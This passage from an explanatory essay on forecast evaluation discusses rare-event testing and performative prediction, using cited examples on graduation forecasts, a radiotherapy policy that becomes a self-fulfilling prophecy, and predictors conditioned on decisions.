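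The tester still needs enough data, because a short record provides little information about small probabilities. If each storm independently has a 0.5% chance of causing a flood, there is a 61% chance that 100 storms pass without one. When a disaster is too rare for its frequency to be estimated, a forecast that passes the tests gives little reason to skip a cheap precaution.

### Forecasts that change what they describe

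Forecasts about people often influence what those people do, whereas a forecast of rain doesn't affect the weather. *Performative paternalism* gives the example of COVID-19 models, whose forecasts prompted measures that changed the course of the pandemic. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it false.

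Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that a forecaster can always find unrefuted forecasts, even when people react to them. The method builds on defensive forecasting, which works against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. People who react to a forecast can't make the task harder than that opponent does. But Perdomo also shows that these forecasts can be the least accurate ones available.

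In one example, the chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise, so no single forecast is exactly right. But suppose the forecaster tosses a coin each time to choose between 50% and 50.1%. The event then happens 51% of the time after the lower forecast and 49.1% of the time after the higher one, so the average forecast and the average rate are both 50.05%. Distinguishers whose output changes only gradually with the forecast have almost no advantage in separating real outcomes from outcomes simulated from the forecasts.

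These forecasts are nearly useless, with an average squared error of about 0.25. If the forecaster always said 100%, the event would happen 99% of the time and the error would be only 0.01. If the event were a student's graduation, half the students would not graduate under the unrefuted forecasts, compared with 1% under the slightly exaggerated forecast of 100%.

The three inequalities still hold here, but they compare the forecasts with rival forecasts on outcomes that the original forecasts helped to produce. Among students who have heard forecasts of about 50%, half graduate, so a rival forecast of 100% looks much worse, with an error of about 0.5. That comparison leaves out how many students would have graduated if they had heard 100%.

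Forecasts can do harm in the same way in medicine. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical centre that has been giving radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because of the side effects, the centre decides to treat only patients with a good survival forecast. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse forecasts, but they are the ones who benefit from radiotherapy.

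Suppose 70% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without radiotherapy, while 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive with it and 20% without it. The new policy withholds radiotherapy from the second group, so their survival falls from 40% to 20%. The model now separates the patients who survive from those who die better than it did before, so the policy would look successful if that were the only check. The old forecast of 40% is now too high. Correcting it to 20% makes the forecasts calibrated, but the centre continues to withhold the treatment.

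Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a centre used to treat everyone alike, a model that is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has made no difference to outcomes. If a forecast of 40% was right for a group while it received the treatment and is still right after the treatment stops, the treatment wasn't affecting that group's survival. But a useful forecast may be refuted because people used it well. Kim and Perdomo describe schools that identify students who are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. If the help works, the students graduate and the forecasts look wrong.

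Kim and Perdomo propose forecasting the outcome of each possible decision. For a patient with a fast-growing tumour, the predictor would give a 40% chance of survival with radiotherapy and 20% without it. For a patient with a slow-growing tumour, it would give 70% in both cases. The centre could then see which patients to treat. Kim and Perdomo extend the argument of Gopalan and colleagues to such predictors and show that one predictor can serve users with opposite aims, such as bringing an event about and preventing it.

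This solution requires data on decisions made at random, as in a randomised trial. Otherwise the treated and untreated patients may differ in ways the records do not show. It also assumes that decisions affect people's outcomes but not their records, which would be false if borrowers changed their spending to get a better credit score. The medical centre could not build such a predictor from its new records alone, because under the new policy no patients with fast-growing tumours receive radiotherapy.
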